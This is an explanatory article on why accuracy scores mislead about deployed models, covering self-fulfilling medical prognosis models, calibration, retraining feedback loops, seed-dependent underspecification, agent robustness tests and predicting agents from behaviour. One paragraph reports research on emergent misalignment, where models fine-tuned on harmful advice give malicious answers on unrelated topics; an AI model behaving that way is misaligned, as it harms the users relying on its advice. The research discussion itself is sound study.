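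| Slow-growing: survived / died | 300 / 200 | 300 / 200 |
| All patients: survived / died | 550 / 450 | 450 / 550 |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.65 |

To find the AUC, pair every survivor with every patient who died. Before the change there are 550 × 450 = 247,500 pairs. The model ranks a pair correctly if the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, which is true of 300 × 250 = 75,000 pairs. It gives both patients the same score if their tumours were of the same kind, which is true of (300 × 200) + (250 × 250) = 122,500 pairs. Counting ties as half,

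AUC before = (75,000 + 61,250) / 247,500 ≈ 0.55

Afterwards there are again 247,500 pairs. The model ranks 300 × 350 = 105,000 of them correctly, and (300 × 200) + (150 × 350) = 112,500 are ties.

AUC after = (105,000 + 56,250) / 247,500 ≈ 0.65

Survival has fallen from 55 to 45 percent. The AUC has risen because all 100 extra deaths occurred among patients whom the model already ranked lower. If the centre had instead withheld radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 55 percent and half of the patients would have avoided the side effects. The AUC would also have stayed at 0.55, so a manager who compared the two policies by AUC would choose the one with 100 more deaths.

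Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than before. They prove that, under their assumptions, the AUC cannot fall if the treatment does not make the predicted event less likely in any group. When the event is survival, this condition holds for any treatment that helps some patients and harms none. The result does not depend on how accurate the model was on the old records, so a model with a high AUC before deployment can still be self-fulfilling.

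The simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases AUC rose by more than 0.1. Doctors already follow policies like the one in the example when they use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome.

### What a change in AUC can mean

A rising AUC is not always a bad sign either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what it means in four cases, defined by whether the predicted event is good or bad and whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one.

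| Predicted event and new policy | Earlier policy | Whose treatment changes | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival: treat patients likely to survive | Treat everyone | Patients unlikely to survive lose it | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival: treat patients likely to survive | Treat no one | Patients likely to survive gain it | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack: treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Patients at low risk lose it | Benefit | Harm |
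| Heart attack: treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Patients at high risk gain it | Harm | Benefit |

In every row, only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's results can change. The AUC rises if the gap between the two groups widens and falls if it narrows. The radiotherapy example is in the first row, where the gap can widen only if the patients with the worse prognosis do even worse.

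The last row contains the opposite mistake. Suppose a model divides a clinic's 1,000 patients into equally large high-risk and low-risk groups. Without a preventive drug, 40 percent of the high-risk group and 10 percent of the low-risk group have heart attacks. The clinic then starts giving the drug to the high-risk group, whose rate falls to 20 percent. Total heart attacks fall from 250 to 150, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the drug has brought the two groups' rates closer together. A clinic that watched only the AUC might withdraw a model whose use prevents 100 heart attacks.

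*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reproduces this effect in a simulation using a published model based on health records. The simulation added treatments for patients the model flagged, and some of those treatments prevented the bad outcome. The AUC fell further as the treatments became more frequent and effective, although the model did not change.

The table assumes that the model uses a single feature with two values, the earlier policy treated either everyone or no one, doctors always follow the new policy, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the earlier policy treated only some patients, the change in AUC may not show whether patients are better off overall. Suppose two hospitals used to treat a random half of each group and now treat only patients with slow-growing tumours.

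| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing: survival untreated / treated | 30% / 50% | 30% / 40% |
| Slow-growing: survival untreated / treated | 60% / 70% | 50% / 70% |
| Overall survival, before → after | 52.5% → 50% | 47.5% → 50% |
| AUC, before → after | 0.625 → 0.70 | 0.625 → 0.70 |

The AUC changes in the same way at both hospitals, but overall survival falls at the first and rises at the second. Real models use many features, and doctors rarely treat everyone alike, so few hospitals could apply the table directly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using it only to check models that hospitals deployed without proper evaluation.

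### Calibration before and after deployment

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a hospital might also check the predicted probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 60 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 60 percent chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, a model that predicts 50 percent survival for fast-growing tumours and 60 percent for slow-growing ones is perfectly calibrated before deployment. After deployment it still predicts 50 percent for fast-growing tumours, but only 30 percent of those patients survive, so a calibration check would detect a change that the AUC does not show.

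Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then acting on it has not changed how often the predicted event happens in either group. The proof rests on a simple identity, which holds for each group:

change in event rate = change in share treated × effect of treatment on the event rate

For fast-growing tumours, the share treated falls from 1 to 0 and treatment adds 20 percentage points to survival, so survival changes by −1 × 20 = −20 points. If the same predictions fit the results before and after doctors start using them, survival cannot have changed in any group. For each group, either doctors treat it as they did before, or the treatment does not affect its survival rate.

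Poor calibration after deployment can thus be a sign that a model is working as intended. In the heart attack example, the model predicts a 40 percent risk and the clinic observes 20 percent, and the difference is the benefit of the drug. In the radiotherapy example, the difference between the predicted 50 percent survival and the observed 30 percent is the harm of withholding treatment. If engineers treat that difference as an ordinary error and update the model, it will predict 30 percent survival for fast-growing tumours. The model will then be perfectly calibrated, and its prediction will seem to justify withholding the treatment.

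A model with good calibration at both times can still be useful for decision-making, although van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is useless. If the centre withholds radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival stays the same in both groups and the model stays calibrated, but half of the patients avoid the side effects. The proof covers only the outcome that the model predicts. With more than two groups, a model can also stay calibrated when outcomes change, because changes in two groups with the same predicted risk may cancel out.

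### Recovery after cardiac arrest

Doctors' predictions can have the same effect as a model's. Many patients who reach hospital after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors often withdraw life support if they expect a poor recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one centre. 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome. The other 1,431 either died after doctors withdrew life support or died of organ failure or another arrest, some perhaps after doctors had limited their treatment. If all the patients had received full treatment, the share who recovered could have been anywhere from 26 percent, if none of the 1,431 recovered, to 86 percent, if all of them did.

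To narrow this range, 38 experts reviewed the 1,431 cases in small groups and independently estimated each patient's chance of recovery with continued life support. In 518 cases, every reviewer put the chance below 1 percent. In 227, every reviewer put it at 1 percent or more, including only 18 where every reviewer put it at 10 percent or more. The reviewers disagreed on the other 686. By these estimates, most of the patients would have died anyway, but some might have lived. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates.

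*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When doctors withdraw life support because they predict that a patient will die, the prediction changes the outcome if the patient would otherwise have recovered. If the patient would have died a week later anyway, it changes only the manner of death. The hospital's record is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the prediction changed the outcome.

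The missing outcomes also make it harder to choose an AI model for this task. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on records from a nearly identical group of patients. One neural network learned only from patients with known outcomes, while another also learned to match the experts' estimates for patients whose outcomes were unknown. On patients with known outcomes, the two networks had AUCs of 0.882 and 0.884. On the other patients, the first network's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the second's by 5.

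The second network is not necessarily better. It came closer to the experts largely by predicting a low chance of recovery for almost everyone, including patients who did recover. Its average squared error on known outcomes was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first network and 0.25 for a model that always predicts 50 percent. Shen and colleagues also stress that the experts' estimates are not ground truth. If the experts share the treating doctors' pessimism, a model trained to match them will learn it too.

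### Retraining on the model's own results

Hospitals often update a model with recent data to keep it accurate, but those data include the effects of the model's earlier predictions. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example in which doctors offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model estimates a 9 percent chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't receive ECMO, and they die. When engineers retrain the model on these deaths, its estimate falls to 0 percent. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's data will never show it, because none of them receive the treatment.

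Retraining a model on outcomes that an earlier model helped improve can also undo the improvement. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) describes a simulation in which half of all cases end badly without a model. When a model flags high-risk cases and people act on the warnings, the share of bad outcomes falls to about 3 percent. A second model trained on these results predicts that the high-risk cases are safe, so the warnings stop. The share of bad outcomes then rises by 47 percentage points, almost back to its original level.

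Boeken and colleagues prove that results recorded under a single policy do not identify the effect of deploying a model. In the radiotherapy example, the recorded survival rate after deployment is 30 percent for untreated patients with fast-growing tumours. That rate would be the same if radiotherapy did nothing for such tumours, in which case the new policy would have caused no deaths.

Their correction needs a record of whatever carries the prediction's influence to the outcome, which in the simplest case is the treatment. First, the hospital uses its data from after deployment to estimate survival for each combination of patient type and treatment. Then it finds out what doctors would have done without the model, for example by asking them to record their intended treatment before they see the prediction. Finally, it averages the survival estimates over those intended treatments. For each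 type of patient,

survival without the model = sum over treatments of (survival with that treatment × share of patients who would have received it without the model)

Suppose doctors override the new radiotherapy policy for a random 10 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours and treat them anyway. Survival among all patients with fast-growing tumours is then 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 30 = 32 percent, and survival over both tumour groups is 46 percent. The overrides let us observe that 50 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours survive when treated. If the doctors' recorded intentions show that they would have treated everyone without the model, survival would have been 55 percent, so deployment lowered survival by 9 percentage points.

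If no doctor ever overrode the policy, the data would include no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, and the method would fail. An unrecorded confounder, such as how strong a patient looked, would also make its answer wrong. A hospital can use the same method before deployment by showing the prediction to a second doctor, who records a decision while the first doctor treats the patient without seeing the prediction. But before deployment, no data can test whether the recorded variables capture all of the prediction's influence.

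*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This would slow the feedback, but it cannot show how patients would have fared with treatments they never received.

Another remedy is to use a model that predicts each patient's outcome under each available treatment. For fast-growing tumours, such a model would predict 50 percent survival with radiotherapy and 30 percent without it, so the centre would see whom to treat. But the centre's old records contain no untreated patients, so it would have to get the 30 percent figure from a randomised trial or from other hospitals.

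The easiest precaution is to record the existing treatment policy and each group's survival before deployment, then track survival as well as accuracy afterwards. In the radiotherapy example, this would show the fall from 55 to 45 percent, though a simple before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of any other changes made at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a trial that randomises caregivers the best test. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the gold standard, but point out that they can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

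Official guidance has so far focused on accuracy. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the American and European medicines regulators plan to monitor mainly predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require developers to report how a model's predictions and the treatments that follow might affect its later performance.

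## Equal test scores, different results when conditions change

A model's results can change even if nobody acts on its predictions, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see a different mix of patients. Such a change in the data is called a distribution shift. Engineers usually test a model on held-out data, which resemble the training data but were not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. These models may rely on different features of the input, so they can perform very differently after a distribution shift.

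When a training procedure is underspecified, a model that relies on the right features can score as high as one that relies on misleading features, but nothing in the training favours it. In a more familiar problem, the misleading feature improves the score. For example, one model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored lower.

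### A case with two features

Suppose a model must predict a number y that always equals a feature x1. In the training data, a second feature x2 also equals x1 in every case. In the X-ray example, x1 could be the shadow on the lung and x2 the mark that one scanner prints. Now consider all models of the form

prediction = w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2

In training, x2 = x1, so the prediction equals x1 whatever w is. All these models have zero error on the training data and on any amount of held-out data of the same kind, so the data do not determine w.

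Then the scanner changes, and x2 becomes independent of x1. Let both have mean 0 and variance 1. The error in a single case is (1 − w)(x2 − x1), and the variance of x2 − x1 is 1 + 1 = 2, so the average squared error is 2(1 − w)².

| w | Error before the shift | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uses only x1) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (uses both equally) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 (uses only x2) | 0 | 2 |

After the shift, the model that uses only x2 does worse than a model that ignores its input and always answers 0, which would have an error of 1.

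Which w the engineers get depends on where training starts. Training usually begins with arbitrary weights, a on x1 and b on x2, and adjusts both repeatedly to reduce the error. Because x1 and x2 are equal in every training case, both weights always receive the same adjustment, and the difference a − b never changes. Training ends when a + b = 1, so

w = (1 + starting a − starting b) / 2

If a starts at 0.5 and b at −0.5, w ends at 1. If the starting values are swapped, w ends at 0. In practice, a random number generator supplies the starting weights, and engineers call the number that initializes it the seed.

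D'Amour and colleagues show the same thing in a model of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people whom one infected person infects per day at the start, and D the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only that rate. It is 0.3 per day if β = 0.5 and D = 5, and also if β = 0.4 and D = 10. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is, in this model,

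1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD

which gives about 23 percent for the first pair and 40 percent for the second. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, forecasts that fitted the early data equally well differed in their peaks by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists who advise governments deal with this by bringing in other data, such as clinical evidence on how long patients stay infectious.

### Models that differ only in their seed

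To find out whether real systems have this problem, D'Amour and colleagues ran the same training procedure many times, changing only the random seed. They checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then looked for differences in how the models performed on stress tests. If every model's score had dropped by the same amount, the cause could have been a feature that any good model was bound to use.

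In one experiment, researchers used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to train 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 and 30 copies of a larger one called BiT, which had first learned from a much bigger collection. They then stress-tested the copies on distorted versions of the ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings.

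| Average accuracy in percent (standard deviation between copies) | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast strongly altered | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Brightness strongly altered | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated photographs followed a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart, although nobody could have told them apart by their scores on ordinary photographs. The larger model did better on every test, but its copies still varied. Changing the brightness barely separated the copies of either model, so the amount of variation depends heavily on how the images are altered.

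Two models with equal accuracy can still give different answers on the ordinary test. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary photographs and 51 percent of those in ObjectNet. A case-by-case log of the ordinary test would show the first disagreement, but not which copy handles pixelation better.

Another experiment used photographs of the retina, which doctors use to find eye disease in diabetics. Ten copies of a diagnostic model differed only in the random starting weights of their final stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set. For the four familiar camera types, the predicted probabilities of two copies were almost equally well calibrated against the true diagnoses, but for the new type their calibration clearly differed. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get a better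 or worse model by chance.

D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, and ran the final round of training 20 separate times from each copy. The resulting 100 models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they all scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on the standard test. A model can do well on that test by answering yes when the two sentences share most of their words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "the judge was warned by the lawyer" and "the judge warned the lawyer". Accuracy varied far more on HANS, a stress test with many such pairs, and its rank correlation with the standard score was only 0.07, so picking the model with the best standard score would have been little better than picking at random for performance on HANS.

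Some of the differences were small or uncertain. A skin-disease model's accuracy seemed to vary between skin types, but chance could explain the variation for most types. But changing the seed is about the smallest change an engineer can make, and different initialization schemes, learning rates or data formats might produce a much wider range of models with equal scores.

### Language models and agents in 2026

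More recent evidence comes from agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten current models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon requires the use of many software applications. For each task, the researchers altered one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes carried over from earlier work or the description of a tool. They removed needed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error, which gave 12 kinds of change. Each altered task was still solvable, though the agent sometimes had to ask the user for missing information.

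| Score | APEX-Agents: original | Altered | Toolathlon: original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same original score on APEX-Agents, but when conditions changed, Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5 percent of its score and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1 percent. On Toolathlon, Hunyuan-3-High lost more, 48.1 percent compared with 40.8 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score of all ten models on APEX-Agents and lost nearly half of it. Models with greater general capability tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and, with ten models, not statistically significant.

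These results show that a score does not determine resilience, but not why. The models come from different companies and learned from different data, unlike the copies of BERT. With 25 tasks, two models can also tie by chance. The results may also be biased. DeepSeek-V4-Pro designed the alterations and was among the least affected models on APEX-Agents, and some of the researchers work for Tencent, which makes Hunyuan.

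Success rates also did not show the added cost of completing altered tasks. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on one, it used an average of 73 percent more tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs accounted for the increase.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring such properties separately from accuracy. It measures robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent with a higher ratio can still be less accurate under changed conditions. Kimi-K3 kept 97.5 percent of its APEX-Agents score on the altered tasks, but its 39.0 was still lower than the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had lost almost half.

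They also measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs in which it succeeds on a task, its consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both succeed half the time, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second a consistency of 0. Running every task once can't distinguish them, but a second run can, because only the first agent will repeat its results. A company could give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but it would have to check everything the second one does. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

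### The same outputs from different networks

Two networks can give the same output for every input they will receive and still change differently when a developer trains them further. For example, two programs might both compute |x|, the size of a number without its sign. One uses a single stored slope for positive and negative numbers, while the other stores a separate slope for each, both equal to 1. No test of their outputs could distinguish the two before retraining. But if a developer retrains both on positive numbers only, to halve the slope, the first program's outputs for negative numbers will also halve, while the second's will stay the same.

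*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce networks that handle one regularity in several unconnected places and mix up things that should be independent. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested how this affects forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training. They built a network by hand that computes |x| with one shared mechanism, and used ordinary training to teach other networks of the same size to compute |x|. They then retrained all the networks on positive numbers only, moving the target slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and back, 20 times. A network that forgets nothing should end where it began. On negative numbers, the hand-built network got slightly worse, while the others deteriorated much faster.

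They repeated the test with networks that draw pictures. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. Others were trained in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures. When the researchers retrained a Picbreeder network on the region around a skull's mouth to make the mouth open and close 30 times, the rest of the face stayed intact, whereas it decayed in the ordinarily trained network. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more, even though the enlarged networks at first drew the same picture.

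The tidy networks' advantage depends on whether the new training fits their structure. When Lehman and Stanley taught the networks to paint an X on one side of the skull, all of them forgot badly. When the new training used a saw-tooth pattern instead of a new slope, the hand-built network forgot more than the ordinary ones. These networks are tiny, and humans designed or bred the tidy ones, so the experiments are weak evidence about the size of the effect in a commercial model. They do show that networks with matching outputs can respond differently to the same update.

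Language models can also develop the same ability in different parts of their networks. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared copies of a very small language model, Pythia-14M, that differed only in their random seed. All of them learned to interpret ambiguous words at a similar pace, but the components most responsible were in different layers. An engineer who inspects the models' internals might find such a difference before an update makes the copies behave differently, though it may never affect behaviour.

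### When ordinary scores do predict

Ordinary test scores are still useful for predicting how a model will perform after conditions change. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 image models on ordinary test data against their accuracy on shifted data. For many kinds of shift, the points lay almost exactly on a line. When the shift was from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.7 percent of the variation across 1,060 models, on a scale that stretches scores near 0 and 100. For satellite images from later years, the line explained 98.4 percent. Accuracy usually fell after the shift, but the models that had been more accurate remained so.

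This is compatible with what happened to the copies of ResNet-50, because a line fitted to thousands of good and bad models is little help in distinguishing models with equal scores. Suppose that accuracy after a shift varies across all models with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that models typically fall 1 point from the line. The line then explains 1 − 1²/15², or 99.6 percent, of the variation. But it predicts no difference between two models with the same ordinary score, which will typically differ by about 1.4 points after the shift. A buyer can therefore rely on the line to choose between a poor model and a good one, but it is much less useful for choosing among five finalists within half a point of one another. D'Amour and colleagues found this with 1,000 genetic models that predict pressure in the eye. The models had similar scores on British patients, and the rank correlation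 between those scores and their scores on other patients was only 0.135.

For language models, the counter-evidence is stronger in one respect. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared over 6,000 model versions saved during training. They found that the training text largely determines how success at predicting text translates into performance on other tasks, and that replacing the whole network design had little effect on this relationship. Two models that learned from the same text and predict it equally well should therefore perform about equally well on later tests. But the tests were ordinary benchmarks, and the paper mostly reported averages, which can hide differences on particular kinds of input. The result is also of little help in comparing two companies' products, because changing the training text shifted the relationship substantially and companies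 rarely disclose what text they used.

The seed also seems to matter less in many language tests than it did for BERT on HANS. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained models with three seeds and tested 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the conditions it was 0.16 or more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' predictions grow more alike across seeds again late in training, while smaller models' never do. Agreement was weakest on rare words. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 new training runs to study the effects of the seed, and the additional seeds made it possible to identify a few unusual runs.

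Training can also favour one solution over another that fits the same examples. Developers who fine-tune a language model on harmful advice in one field often find that it gives malicious answers on unrelated topics too. Anna and Ed, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, produced a model that gives bad medical advice but behaves normally elsewhere, though they had to penalise changes in its other answers to do so. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a later paper on this work, reports that the broadly harmful solution is more stable and efficient. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well while behaving better in general. The examples fit both narrow and broad misbehaviour, but the usual training method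 largely determined which one the model learned. This is a reason not to assume that all conceivable models with a good score are equally likely.

### Where the correlation breaks

Miller and colleagues also found shifts for which the line fails. One involved microscope images of breast cancer tissue, which hospitals stain and photograph differently. Among models that were 95 percent accurate on familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, the same as guessing, to 95 percent. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so random seeds do not fully explain it. Training on artificially varied images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

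*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that models with higher ordinary test accuracy can even have lower accuracy after a shift, if some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. A model may use the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, and this does no harm until those features change.

A strong correlation on average can also hide a failure for a large group. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of similar cases in shifted test sets, some of them large, for which the correlation does not hold. According to MIT EECS's article on the study, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75 percent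 of patients at another.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A beats model B at the first hospital, and the second hospital has 1,000 patients.

| Correct diagnoses at the second hospital | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (750 patients) | 600 (80%) | 640 (85%) |
| Smaller group (250 patients) | 240 (96%) | 150 (60%) |
| All patients | 840 (84%) | 790 (79%) |

Model A is still better overall, as expected from its score at the first hospital, but it is worse for three patients in four. Salaudeen and colleagues searched for groups in which the relationship fails, so their result shows that such groups exist. The relationship would often hold in a group chosen for other reasons.

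One partial warning sign requires no true diagnoses from the new hospital. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compared how often pairs of models agree on ordinary data with how often they agree on shifted data. Agreement before and after a shift was closely correlated when accuracy was, and weakly correlated otherwise. A hospital could therefore run several models on unlabelled images from its new scanner and check whether their agreement is still closely correlated with their agreement on the original data. This pattern held on the datasets tested but may not hold on the next one.

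### How stress tests separate the models

A stress test distinguishes models with equal test scores by creating cases in which the competing features have different values. In the two-feature example, one case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 is enough, because the model's prediction is then w.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. A stratified test divides existing data into groups, for example by scanner, and compares accuracy between them. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as images from a scanner not used in training. A contrastive test changes one thing about a single case and checks whether the model's answer changes or stays the same as it should. For example, erasing the scanner's mark from an X-ray should not change the diagnosis. This test gives the most direct evidence of what a model relies on, but the edited image must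 be realistic, or the model may respond to traces of the editing.

Engineers can build the same test into training by using data from several environments. Suppose they draw half of the training cases from the first hospital, where x2 = x1, and half from a second, where x2 is independent of x1. The average error is then half of 2(1 − w)², or (1 − w)², which is zero only for the model with w = 1. The second hospital helps only because the relationship between the features differs there. If it used the same scanner for the same kind of ward, all the models would still have the same error.

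Removing a signal that may be unreliable in new conditions need not lower a model's accuracy on ordinary data. D'Amour and colleagues examined a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, and found that copies with similar scores relied to different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered. Both signals may reflect staffing and hospital routine more than the patient's condition. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamps scored just as well on ordinary data.

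Small groups make the evidence less trustworthy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting models that rely on misleading features. When there were very few examples from the groups in which the feature misleads, scores on the data used to choose a model were much too optimistic, and in one case they led to a worse choice. If there are only two such examples, a model that guesses randomly between two answers has a one in four chance of getting both right, so if engineers try 20 useless settings, about five will get both right.

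A stress test result also applies only to the copy of the model that was tested. BERT copies with equal standard scores did very differently on HANS, so a good result for one copy cannot be assumed to hold for another, and a buyer should repeat the test after each update. Passing one stress test is also little evidence that a model will pass a different one. Among the 100 BERT models, correlations between results on different stress tests were mostly weak, except where two tests targeted the same weakness.

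Test designers may also overlook the most damaging changes if they consider only crashes and missing tools. Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a tool's description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. An agent that reads a false description can still call the tool and gets no error message, so it has no sign that anything is wrong. In 30 failures that the researchers examined closely, the agent rarely questioned the altered information.

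A third feature shows why no list of passed tests can settle the matter by itself. Suppose x3 also equals x1 at both hospitals, perhaps because it reflects a habit that their radiographers share, and consider models of the form

prediction = u·x1 + v·x2 + (1 − u − v)·x3

Zero error at both hospitals requires v = 0, so the engineers have excluded every model that relies on the scanner's mark. But u can still take any value. If x3 becomes independent of x1 at a third hospital, with mean 0 and variance 1, the error will be 2(1 − u)². A model with u = 0 would have passed every scanner test with zero error, but its error at the third hospital would be 2. To detect this beforehand, someone would have had to suspect the radiographers' habit or collect data from a hospital that did not share it.

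## What past decisions show about decisions in new conditions

The models in the scanner example only make predictions. An AI agent also chooses actions, and people who have seen its choices in one setting often want to know what it will choose in another. For example, a hospital with years of records from an agent that recommends treatments may want to use it for patients who take a newly approved drug. If the agent recommends whatever it expects to work best, its advice will depend on how well it expects each treatment to work for these patients, and the old records may fit more than one such expectation.

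In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much one can infer from such records. They assume the agent behaves as if it used an internal causal model, a set of rules for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. With these rules, one could calculate the expected result of each action, even in conditions the agent has never met. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility under this model. Utility is a score from 0 to 1, such as 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The assumption concerns only behaviour, so the network need not contain anything that looks like a list of rules.

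They also assume that the agent is "grounded" in the setting where people observed it, meaning that for every action, its internal model gives the same frequencies of results as the real setting does. This assumption is reasonable if the agent learned by trial and error in that setting. The observer knows these frequencies too, which requires the agent to have tried every action at least occasionally. The observer lacks only the internal model, and many models may reproduce the same frequencies.

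### The medical example

In an example by Bellot and colleagues, an agent chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient is in one of five equally likely states, which nobody can observe. Blood pressure is 1 in states 1 and 4 and 0 in the other three. A hospital now wants to use the agent for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1.

The table gives the results of treatment 0, then treatment 1, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Models A and B are two internal models the agent might have.

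| Hidden state | Usual blood pressure | Results before the second drug, both models | Blood pressure fixed at 1, model A | Blood pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Success rate | | 2/5, 3/5 | 1/5, 4/5 | 4/5, 2/5 |

Before the second drug, the two models agree in every row, so they produce identical observations. Treatment 1 works more often, and an agent with either model recommends it. Once the drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1, an agent with model A still recommends treatment 1, while an agent with model B switches to treatment 0.

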